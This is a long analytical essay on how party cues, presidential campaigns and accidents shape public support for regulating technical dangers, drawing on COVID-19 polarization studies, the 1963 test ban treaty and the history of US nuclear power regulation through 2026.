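COVID-19 divided Americans by party within weeks. In an early May 2020 poll cited in *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*, 92% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately. Differences in personal circumstances do not seem to explain this gap. In a study of 6,383 American adults described in *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, party predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did.

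An experiment gives stronger evidence that the messenger mattered. Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, surveyed 12,955 people in seven countries, including Brazil, Israel, Italy and South Korea. They attributed policies for managing the pandemic to politicians from one side, a coalition of both sides, or experts outside politics. Policies attributed to politicians from one side divided the public, while those attributed to coalitions or experts had wider support. The United States was not unusually divided. A second experiment, in which Americans judged plans for distributing vaccines internationally, gave the same results.

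Existing hostility between the parties makes such effects stronger. In *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020) found that the people who had most disliked the other party before the pandemic were also the most likely to treat apparently non-political questions about COVID-19 as party matters. In a study of opinion on drilling and immigration, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that when the parties are far apart, people rely more on party endorsements and less on the substance of a policy, and feel more confident in the opinions they form this way.

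### A model of leaders who shape opinion

These studies treat division as a side effect of what politicians say. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) instead asks how much public division leaders would choose if they could control it. AI-written persuasion may make such control cheaper.

The model has two possible policies, 1 and 0. In each period, circumstances determine which one the ruling elite wants, and it wants policy 1 with probability π. A share *p* of the public supports policy 1. The elite can enact a policy only if a majority supports it, but if *p* is exactly one half, it can choose either. The elite gains *H* if the policy it wants is enacted. It can move public support from *p* to *p*′ at a cost that is the same in either direction and rises increasingly steeply with the size of the change.

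As an invented example, let *H* = 1 and let the cost of moving public support from *p* to *p*′ be 25(*p*′ − *p*)². If the elite wants policy 1 and only 35% of the public supports it, raising support to 50% costs 25 × 0.15², or about 0.56. This is less than *H*, so it is worthwhile. Raising support further would increase the cost without any added benefit.

Now suppose 65% already support the policy the elite wants, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next period. If it does nothing now, it faces an even chance of paying 0.56 later to bring support down to 50%, an expected cost of 0.28. If it lowers support to 60% now, at a cost of 0.06, the later move would cost 0.25, or 0.125 on average, for a total of about 0.19. The elite therefore does better by weakening support for its own current policy. Kunievsky proves that a single elite always leaves opinion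 where it is or moves it towards an even split, and that it moves opinion faster when persuasion is cheaper.

The result changes when two elites with opposite goals take turns in power. If the public is evenly divided, the next elite can reverse the policy at no cost. The elite in power may therefore prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority large enough that reversing it would cost the rival as much as the policy is worth. With the same numbers, that majority is 70%, because moving opinion by 20 points costs 1, the value of the policy. If persuasion costs a quarter as much, the majority has to be 90%. If it costs even less, no majority is large enough, and in Kunievsky's simulations opinion drifts back towards an even split.

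The model's main result does not fit catastrophic-risk regulation well. In the model, a single elite wants a divided public, which is easier to sway, because it expects to change its own mind. An official who wants reactor rules to last for decades would not want voters who can easily be turned against those rules. Kunievsky also measures division across the whole public, so a country where each party is split internally can look the same as one where the parties oppose each other, as they do on climate change. The elite can move opinion in whichever direction it chooses, whereas the politicians in Nicholson's study drove some voters the other way. Legislators can also pass or block a technical rule without a public majority when few people base their vote on the issue.

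The result for two rivals is more useful because it suggests that a sponsor who expects a hostile successor has good reason to seek broad support instead of a bare majority. But the model assumes that the rivals always want opposite things. On many technical dangers, both parties want to prevent the disaster and disagree only about the cost. Kunievsky offers proofs and simulations, but nobody appears to have tested the model on a real regulatory dispute.

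### What seems to keep the parties together

Having sponsors from both parties is the approach with the best evidence. Experiments by Flores and colleagues in several countries support it directly. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) found agreement across party lines among both Canadian politicians and the Canadian public early in the pandemic, although Canada differs from the United States in many other ways. The ozone treaty, which a Republican administration helped to negotiate, is a historical example.

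A sponsor from the more sceptical party may help even after an issue has divided people. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change and found that it could have more effect when it came from Republican leaders or military officials. But one such sponsor may not be enough. In 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. Gostin writes in *Mandatory HPV Vaccination and Political Debate* that conservative religious groups objected to such mandates because they thought the mandates were likely to condone premarital sex and weaken parents' rights. The Texas legislature revoked the order.

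There is moderately strong evidence for messengers outside party politics, such as the experts in the pandemic experiments and the military officials in the climate experiment. But experts can take sides too. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that political ideology predicted critical care physicians' beliefs about treatments, as it did laypeople's. One cause was a preference for partisan cable news.

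These messengers may also do more good before the parties take opposing sides. Jack Zhou reported in RealClimate (2016), a website about climate science, that Republicans who read persuasive messages about climate change became more opposed to government action and more certain of their views. That conflicts with the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, in which arguments persuaded people even when their party's leader disagreed. They tested many policies, so their result is probably the better guide to most issues, but climate change may be an exception.

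The evidence is weakest for the effect of low prominence. The main support is a comparison of the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines, which both protect against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect beliefs about risk, most parents learned about the hepatitis B vaccine from their child's paediatrician. Most people heard about the proposal for universal HPV vaccination from cable news and other partisan coverage of a fight over state mandates. The vaccines also differed in other ways, such as the age at which children received them, so the comparison cannot show that publicity alone caused the conflict over the HPV vaccine.

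Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues (2010) tested part of this explanation in *Controversy undermines support for state mandates on the human papillomavirus vaccine*. Support for the mandates fell when they told people that the policy was controversial, but support for vaccination in general did not. Their result shows that controversy can reduce support for a policy, but not that it divides the parties.

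Officials also cannot keep an issue quiet if an opponent wants to publicise it, and sometimes they publicise it themselves. McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, surveyed 1,203 people in the rural western United States and concluded that the name of the Democratic climate programme was itself a party cue. A duller name might have provoked fewer Republicans, but it would also have attracted less attention from the voters the sponsors hoped to persuade.

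## Winning agreement by argument: presidents, town halls and the 1963 test ban

An official who wants to regulate a technical danger can offer reasons as well as a party label, and may hope the reasons will persuade voters of both parties. Presidents are best placed to try this because they can speak to the whole country on television, but they rarely succeed.

### What presidential speeches change

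In *On Deaf Ears* (2003), the political scientist George Edwards examined hundreds of polls to see whether recent presidents had changed public opinion by campaigning for their policies. According to a summary at the bookseller Powell's Books, even great communicators usually failed to win public support for their main proposals. Their speeches helped mostly by shoring up support they already had. Edwards paid special attention to Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton because both were known for being persuasive. According to *Clinton and Health Care* (2012), a post about the book on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Reagan repeatedly asked Americans to support aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, but the idea became less popular the more he spoke.

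National polls can hide some of a speech's effects, because gains in one party and losses in the other cancel out. Presidents may also speak most about policies that are losing support, and a speech that slows the loss will look like a failure. Edwards's evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that presidents seldom win a national majority through speeches than for the claim that their speeches have no effect.

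Brandice Canes-Wrone, in *Who Leads Whom?* (2006), found that presidents mostly publicise proposals that voters already like, and that doing so gets presidents more of what they want from Congress. The publicity works by raising the issue's salience. In the earlier chlorine example, a legislator who supported a bill that 800 of 1,000 voters favoured would lose a net 20 votes. If a president's speech made another 50 of those 800 care enough to base their vote on the issue, the legislator would instead gain a net 30 votes by supporting the bill, even though no voter had changed sides.

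Jeffrey Cohen found direct evidence of this effect on salience in *Presidential Rhetoric and the Public Agenda* (1995). When presidents gave more of their State of the Union address to a subject, more people afterwards named it as the country's most important problem. Whether the president said anything of substance about it made little difference. The effect usually faded within a year, though it lasted longer for foreign policy.

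Politicians also use polls to decide how to argue. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro found that the Clinton White House used polling on its failed 1993–94 health-care plan mainly to choose words and arguments for a policy it had already settled on. They call this "crafted talk". A president who does this can appear to follow public opinion while trying to change it.

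### Town halls with members of Congress

Meetings with politicians are easier to test by experiment than national speeches. In *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues (2015) invited randomly chosen constituents to 20 online town halls. Twelve members of the House of Representatives, five Republicans and seven Democrats, held 19 sessions on immigration in 2006, each with about 20 constituents. Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, held one session on the treatment of terrorism suspects in 2008, with 175 people attending.

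Of the people who had agreed to take part, some received only neutral background reading, while others also received an invitation to a session. Constituents typed questions, a screener posted them in roughly the order they arrived, and the politician answered aloud. The researchers surveyed both groups a week later and, after the election, asked how they had voted.

| Effect of attending, on a scale from 0 to 1 | House sessions | Senate session |
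|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the main issue discussed | 0.144 | 0.092 |
| Agreement on a related issue hardly discussed | 0.033* | −0.054* |
| Trust in the politician | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Approval of the politician | 0.076 | 0.107 |
| Intention to vote for the politician | 0.138 | 0.105 |
| Reported vote for the politician | 0.098* | 0.131 |

Chance could easily explain the results marked with an asterisk, and three others are borderline: agreement in the Senate session, approval in the House sessions and the reported vote for Levin.

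The main issue in the House sessions was whether unauthorised immigrants should be able to become citizens. Participants moved towards their representative's position on that, but not measurably on how many immigrants to admit legally, which hardly came up. Levin's constituents moved towards him on waterboarding, but not on closing the Guantánamo Bay prison, which nobody mentioned. If people had simply adopted all the views of a politician they had warmed to, their opinions should also have moved on the issues that got little or no discussion.

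The politicians generally persuaded supporters of other parties about as much as supporters of their own, and where the two groups clearly differed, their own party's supporters moved less. This is more encouraging than the experiments in which a famous opponent's endorsement put voters off, perhaps because few people dislike their local representative as intensely as they dislike a rival presidential candidate.

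The figures apply only to people who attended. In Levin's study, 175 of the 462 people invited (38%) attended. The researchers essentially divided the difference between the invited and uninvited groups by that share, so a gain in trust of 0.105 among attendees corresponds to a gain of about 0.04 across everyone invited. The participants were also paid volunteers, who were probably more willing to listen than most voters.

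The researchers checked whether the effect on approval of Levin lasted, but not whether the changes in policy views did. The effect on approval fell from 0.107 after a week to 0.049 after three months. The later figure is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size, but the decline could also be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't show that arguments persuaded people. The comparison group read the facts but did not hear the politician, so attendees received an elite cue and an argument together. Minozzi and colleagues acknowledge that reasons, authority or emotion could each have produced the effect. They argue against one version of the cue explanation, that people merely learned what their party believed, because supporters of other parties also moved toward the politician's view. But the state legislators' short letters, which contained very little argument, also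 moved people who had disagreed with the legislators.

Even if the method works, it reaches few people. A representative who met 175 new constituents every week would meet about 9,100 in a year, a little over 1% of a district of 700,000.

### Opinion on nuclear testing before Kennedy's campaign

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, appears to be a national success for the persuasion that town halls achieve on a small scale. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President John F. Kennedy "convinced a fearful public and a divided Senate" to support it over two months. If that is right, a president persuaded the public to accept rules on a highly technical danger before any disaster had happened at home.

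The public feared nuclear testing long before Kennedy's campaign. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air, and one of the crew died. Scientists warned that fallout could cause cancer and genetic damage. In 1957 the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which called on all countries to stop testing. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, describes a "full-blown fallout scare" in the years before the treaty.

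The most thorough study of the polls is Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989), a doctoral thesis that draws on 61 surveys about testing. It shows that fear of fallout did not turn most Americans against testing. Between 1955 and 1961, the share who could explain what fallout was rose from 17% to 56%, yet most people usually wanted American tests to continue. In 1961, 61% thought the amount of fallout then in the air was not dangerous. Only about 10 to 20% of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or supporting a treaty.

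Americans were more willing to stop hydrogen bomb tests if the Soviet Union had to stop too. In surveys in 1955 and 1956, about 80% opposed stopping American tests and 15% favoured it. When interviewers asked the opponents about an agreement under which all countries would stop, 62% called it a good idea, which is about half of the whole public (0.80 × 0.62). If the 15% who favoured stopping would also have accepted an agreement, support for a treaty was already about 65%, at least seven years before Kennedy's campaign.

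Politicians often missed this distinction. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate in the 1956 presidential election, proposed ending large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Most of the people who wrote to him and to the White House about the proposal supported it, but voters in general did not. Opinion on testing split sharply by party until about six months after the election. Graham concludes that the letters, the campaign crowds and the activists around Stevenson had misled him about the public.

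His opponent, President Dwight Eisenhower, later agreed to negotiate a ban, but American voters were only one influence on him. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* recounts that he told weapons scientists the United States was "up against an extremely difficult world opinion situation". In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated.

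Eisenhower's change of position also gives some evidence of presidential leadership. In 1955 and 1956, college-educated Americans were less likely than other Americans to support a test ban agreement. After Eisenhower began to speak in favour of one in 1957, they became more likely to. This fits Zaller's theory, in which people who follow politics closely are the most likely to receive a president's message. The wider public, which had supported an agreement before Eisenhower did, changed its views much less.

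### Kennedy's campaign for the treaty

The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Afterwards Kennedy used Cousins as an unofficial messenger to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Cousins returned from his second visit in April 1963 and urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, drew on a draft by Cousins.

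Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on June 10. He argued that total war no longer made sense, announced that the United States was stopping tests in the atmosphere, and said that senior negotiators would meet in Moscow. They reached agreement on July 25. The next evening he told a television audience that a limited ban was safer for the United States than an unlimited arms race. He also appealed to fear of fallout, saying that atmospheric tests had "so alarmed mankind".

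Kennedy also set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to press the Senate to approve the treaty. Cousins planned the committee's campaign with White House officials and congressional leaders, and debated the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of the treaty, on television. Graham credits the groups that Cousins brought together with finally making the argument that suited public opinion. Earlier campaigners had concentrated on fallout, but by late spring 1963 these groups were stressing that the treaty would bind the Soviet Union too.

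Kennedy needed two-thirds of the senators present to vote for the treaty. Twenty-three senators had consistently opposed him on related issues, so about a dozen more could have defeated the treaty. He and his defence secretary worked to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. In return, the Chiefs got promises of more underground testing and of preparations to resume atmospheric tests if necessary. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

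### How much opinion Kennedy changed

No poll asked the same question just before and just after the June speech, so nobody can measure its effect directly. The closest evidence is a survey by Kennedy's own pollster, which Harris (1963) reported on July 8 in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*. It found that 47% of the public favoured a ban without conditions and 26% favoured one with conditions, usually that the Soviet Union keep its word or accept inspections, while 17% were opposed. Only 10% of the public gave reducing fallout as their reason for supporting a ban. In the same survey, 82% approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviet Union did, which again shows that most people wanted both countries to stop but did not want the United States to stop alone.

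The July figure is only eight points higher than the 65% for 1955 and 1956, and because the questions differed, the gap may not reflect a real change in opinion. If it does, the speech could have caused at most part of that change, along with the missile crisis and several more years of concern about testing.

Kennedy may have had more effect after July. Graham reports that polls during the Senate debate put support for the treaty anywhere from about 60% to over 80%. The higher figures would suggest a substantial rise, but by then the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. People who had told Harris's interviewers that they favoured a ban only if the Soviet Union went along might now support it fully without having been persuaded by anything Kennedy said.

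The lower figures also overstate how many people had a view. In August, 77% told Gallup that they had heard of the agreement, and 63% of those, or about 49% of all adults, wanted the Senate to approve it. A Survey Research Center poll cited in *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) found that 21.5% of men and 47.3% of women had no opinion or had not heard of the treaty. About 13% of each opposed it, so at most about 65% of men and 40% of women were in favour.

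The treaty also had low salience. When pollsters asked in 1959 what the country's most important problem was, only 1 to 3% of respondents named nuclear testing. In November 1963, two months after the Senate vote, only 2% mentioned the test ban when asked which of Kennedy's accomplishments were important to them. Support for a treaty was thus largely latent.

The evidence suggests that Kennedy organised support for the treaty far more than he created it. He turned a general wish for an agreement into a definite text, gave sympathetic groups something to campaign for, and bargained with the military. The polls helped him by showing senators that they had little to gain from a long fight, and the Democratic National Committee reprinted Harris's survey. Other causes lay outside American opinion. A writer in The New York Review of Books doubted that public pressure alone would have produced the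 treaty, and gave much of the credit to the missile crisis and to Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race.

This account depends heavily on Graham, who set out to show that mass opinion influences arms control and is not simply handed down by leaders. His polls are good evidence that support for a treaty came before Kennedy's speeches. His evidence about what Kennedy knew is weaker, because it comes partly from an interview with a former White House aide more than 25 years later. According to Graham, Kennedy chose to pursue a limited treaty before he knew how popular an agreement with the Soviet Union was. He learned this from how crowds responded to his speeches, and several advisers believed he then regretted not having sought a ban on underground tests as well.

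Better polling might not have won Kennedy a complete test ban. A private count in the spring of 1963 put it ten votes short in the Senate, and the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that American officials thought necessary to detect underground explosions. But with better polling, he would have known that voters were less of an obstacle than the Senate, the military and the Soviet Union.

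## How accidents raise public attention: the case of nuclear power

The Cuban missile crisis and years of news about fallout helped Kennedy win support for the test ban. Officials who worry about other technical dangers usually have no comparable events or news coverage to help them until an accident happens. Political scientists have several theories about what happens after an accident. Nuclear power is a good test of these theories because it has had three famous accidents and about seventy years of regulation.

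### Why attention rises and falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a problem is already serious but alarms only experts and interest groups. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is confident that government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's cause, as drivers do from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue usually takes its place. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that government set up during the alarm usually survive.

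Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that harm a minority, arise from something that benefits a majority or a powerful group, and are not exciting in themselves. Reactor safety fits this description well because few people live beside a plant, everyone uses electricity, and a plant running normally gives television nothing to show. But Downs did not say how long each stage should last, so almost any rise and fall in attention fits his theory. Many of his examples, such as poverty, harm people every day, but a reactor may harm nobody for decades, so there is even less to hold the public's interest.

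John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some alarms lead to laws and others do not. It describes three largely separate processes. Problems gain and lose attention, specialists work on proposals, often for years, and political conditions change with elections and the national mood. A major change becomes likely when someone brings a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity together during a short "policy window". An accident can open the window, but it may close before policy changes if nobody has a workable proposal ready.

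The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones were more interested in the long periods when little changes. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the proposal for a book they published two years later, outlined a study of eight issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. In their theory, while the public is enthusiastic about a new technology, its industry and friendly officials set up institutions that let them control decisions about it, an arrangement called a policy monopoly. It can last for decades, with only small changes in policy. But if critics persuade people to see the technology differently, and find courts, state governments or other congressional committees willing to hear them, each success makes the next one easier and the monopoly can collapse quickly. The theory is better at explaining why such collapses are sudden than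 at predicting when they will happen.

Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that a focusing event has more effect on policy when an organised group is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed Congress to prepare for future earthquakes, but few people did the same for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for victims of the latest storm. Visible harm also matters. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law that it had failed to agree on for over a decade. When a reactor accident leaves no visible damage, supporters and opponents of nuclear power can more easily interpret it as they like.

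### Rules that nobody had demanded

No accident prompted the United States to begin regulating nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors for the first time and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, to write safety rules for them. A company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the law mainly to a wish to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and other countries and to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. In the few polls from those years, the public was highly favourable to nuclear power.

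These were quiet politics, and industry had a great deal of influence. Private insurers would cover no more than $60 million of damage from a reactor accident. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant it was building unless the government provided more cover. The Price–Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million rather arbitrarily, since nobody knew how to estimate the damage. The law guaranteed victims some compensation, but its main purpose was to encourage investment.

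The same law made licensing more open, because of a quarrel among officials. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC approved construction anyway, by three votes to one, and refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan. Anderson responded by amending the insurance bill to require the AEC to publish its advisers' reports on licence applications and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked the amendments but accepted them because it badly wanted the insurance.

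Anderson thus won safety reforms without help from public opinion, by attaching them to something the industry needed. In 1966 some of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted, which showed that the advisers' concern had been reasonable, but the accident harmed nobody and set off no national debate.

### How the regulator lost public trust

The AEC had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The agency took safety seriously but treated the industry's growth as more urgent. This caused little trouble until the dispute over fallout from weapons tests made people worry about radiation from any source. The first large protests against planned reactors followed, and in 1963 and 1964 they helped stop a reactor in New York City and another near California's San Andreas fault.

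Orders for reactors then rose quickly. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The new reactors were also much larger. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if the fuel in a large reactor melted, it might break through the containment building, which experts had counted on to hold in radiation if all other safeguards failed. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the fuel with water if a pipe breaks.

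In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model reactor nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the simulated fuel. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it rushed to issue temporary rules. The results became public anyway, and the AEC then held hearings that lasted 135 days, during which its own experts disagreed in public.

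Other disputes also damaged trust in the AEC. Environmentalists attacked it for refusing to regulate the hot water that plants discharged into rivers, and in 1971 a federal court found that the agency had made a "mockery" of a new environmental law. That year the AEC proposed cutting the limit on radiation releases from plants by a factor of about 100, although most plants already released far less than the existing limit. The proposal did little to reassure many critics, who distrusted the agency and doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

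Walker and Wellock judge that by the summer of 1971 distrust of the AEC was growing and support for nuclear power was falling. They attribute part of this to a wider loss of faith in government during the Vietnam War. Their criticism of the AEC's secrecy is more convincing because they were historians employed by its successor and might have been expected to defend the AEC. They are harsher on its opponents, some of whom they call inaccurate and one-sided.

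Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974, in a way that closely fits Kingdon's theory. Congressional staff had considered the idea in the 1950s but advised against it, mainly because qualified people were scarce. Critics revived it, and one compared the AEC's double role to letting a fox guard a henhouse. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 created the opportunity, because President Richard Nixon wanted a new agency that could license reactors faster. The proposal could therefore appeal both to an industry that wanted quicker decisions and to critics who wanted an independent regulator. President Gerald Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy.

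### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Over the next five days, about 144,000 people left the area. But the containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

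Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls taken by January 1980. The Harris poll found supporters of building more plants leading opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point shortly afterwards. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared for part of the autumn after a presidential commission reported on the accident, and was 12 points in January. This looks like Downs's cycle, although the polls measured support for nuclear power rather than attention to it.

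Gallup asked Americans about a plant in their own area, and about cutting back nuclear operations until the government had stricter rules.

| Position | 1976 | April 1979 | 1980 | June 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a nuclear plant in their area | 45% | 60% | – | 73% |
| For cutting back until rules are stricter | 40% | 66% | 55% | 66% |

The 1979 column is from the week after Three Mile Island and the 1986 column is from two months after Chernobyl. Opposition to local plants rose 15 points between the first two polls, but most of the increase probably happened before Three Mile Island, during the years of dispute over safety and the environment. The two polls were almost three years apart, and Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978. When CBS News and The New York Times repeated Harris's question just after the accident, the answers had hardly changed.

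Other polls found that more people had kept their views than the headlines suggested. In one poll reported in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points.

Public support for new rules depended heavily on how pollsters worded their questions. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered. But only 21% to 26% opposed new licences if the government required better safety standards, and at most about 20% wanted to close every plant. The most likely explanation is that most people wanted safer reactors but had no firm view on how to get them, which left the details to the NRC.

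The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. It imposed stricter training and testing for operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and required an emergency plan for everyone within ten miles of a plant. It also set up an office to study reports from working reactors. Once it resumed licensing, it granted full licences to more than 40 reactors over nine years. Most of these reactors had been under construction since the 1970s. Utilities placed their last order for a new reactor in 1978, before the accident.

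### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the difference between countries

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far worse. The Soviet reactor had no containment building, and its radiation spread across Europe. A poll in May found 78% of Americans opposed to building more nuclear plants. American rules hardly changed, because the NRC concluded that American reactors were too different from the Soviet one for the accident to require changes.

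In one respect, federal policy even moved against public opinion. New York and Massachusetts were trying to stop two nearly finished plants, Shoreham on Long Island and Seabrook in New Hampshire, by refusing to help with emergency plans. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could license a plant based on the utility's own emergency plan if a state would not cooperate. Seabrook opened in 1990. Shoreham never produced commercial power, because its owner agreed to hand it over to the state for closure. A governor's refusal to give way helped opponents more than record national opposition did.

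In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* describes a jump in American opposition to new plants and cites a poll that month in which 60% did not want one in their community. That was close to the 59% who opposed a local plant in 2007 (Gallup, 2026). When Gallup asked about using nuclear energy in general, supporters outnumbered opponents in every poll from 2004 through 2015. Gallup found a majority opposed only in 2016, five years after Fukushima, when gas was cheap. Its *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) suggests that energy prices explain this. That explanation rests only on timing, but the distant accident clearly did not determine American opinion for long.

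In 2012 the NRC responded to the Fukushima accident by ordering plants to keep portable equipment for cooling reactors after a loss of power, to install better instruments in the pools that hold used fuel, and, at reactors similar to Fukushima's, to improve the vents that release pressure. A month earlier, it had licensed two new reactors in Georgia, the first it had approved for construction since 1978. Its chairman voted against the licenses because he wanted a binding promise that the reactors would meet the post-Fukushima rules.

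Germany's response was much more drastic. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010. Within days of the Fukushima accident, it took the seven oldest offline, and in June 2011 parliament voted to close them all by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short delay during an energy shortage. People in Britain and France saw the same pictures on television, but both countries kept their reactors. Britain also went on planning new ones after its chief nuclear inspector found no fundamental weakness in the existing plants.

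Germany had a proposal ready because a government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. It also had a large antinuclear movement, a party that represented it, and an important state election two weeks after the accident, which led to the first state government headed by a Green. Kingdon and Birkland would look for these conditions, but there are too few countries to compare to tell which mattered most.

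The German decision also shows that reacting to one danger can increase another. Electricity from fossil fuels replaced much of the lost nuclear power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

Japan had repeated the AEC's mistake by placing its nuclear regulator in the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry in 2012 blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulator and the company that ran the plant. Japan created an independent regulator that September, almost 38 years after the United States had done so without a major accident to prompt it.

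### American opinion and licensing by 2026

Americans have since become much more supportive of nuclear power. The share who favour building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to about six in ten, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*. In March 2026, 46% told Gallup that the country should put more emphasis on nuclear energy, the highest share since it first asked in 2013 (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026). Still, 53% would oppose a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001.

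The parties are also fairly close on this subject, though how close depends on the question. Republicans and Democrats were 10 points apart on giving nuclear power more emphasis, compared with 59 points on wind. In a survey of 3,524 adults that Pew Research Center (2026) also ran in March, 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, both up since 2022, according to Kennedy and Kikuchi. When Gallup asked in 2025 whether people favoured using nuclear energy, the gap was 28 points.

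Licensing policy has moved in the same direction. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk, and to finish revising its regulations by November 2026.

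Voters did not force these changes either. Of the dozen issues Gallup tracks, the availability and cost of energy was among those that worried Americans least in 2025. Technology companies, by contrast, urgently wanted electricity for their data centres. Low public attention has now allowed officials to loosen safety rules, as it allowed such rules to be introduced in the 1950s.

Supporters of the changes have a reasonable case, because slow licensing adds to the cost of reactors, and the coal burned instead kills people every year. But Libby used much the same argument in 1955, and the AEC's reputation suffered when people concluded that it had put the industry first. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, which made it harder for the agency to appear independent. If the public again comes to see its regulator as a promoter of nuclear power, the NRC will have more trouble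 reassuring people after the next accident, even if its assurances are correct.

### The cost of waiting for an accident

Officials had already introduced licensing, public hearings and an independent regulator for nuclear power before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident led to stricter rules, mostly on how companies trained operators, reported faults and planned for emergencies.

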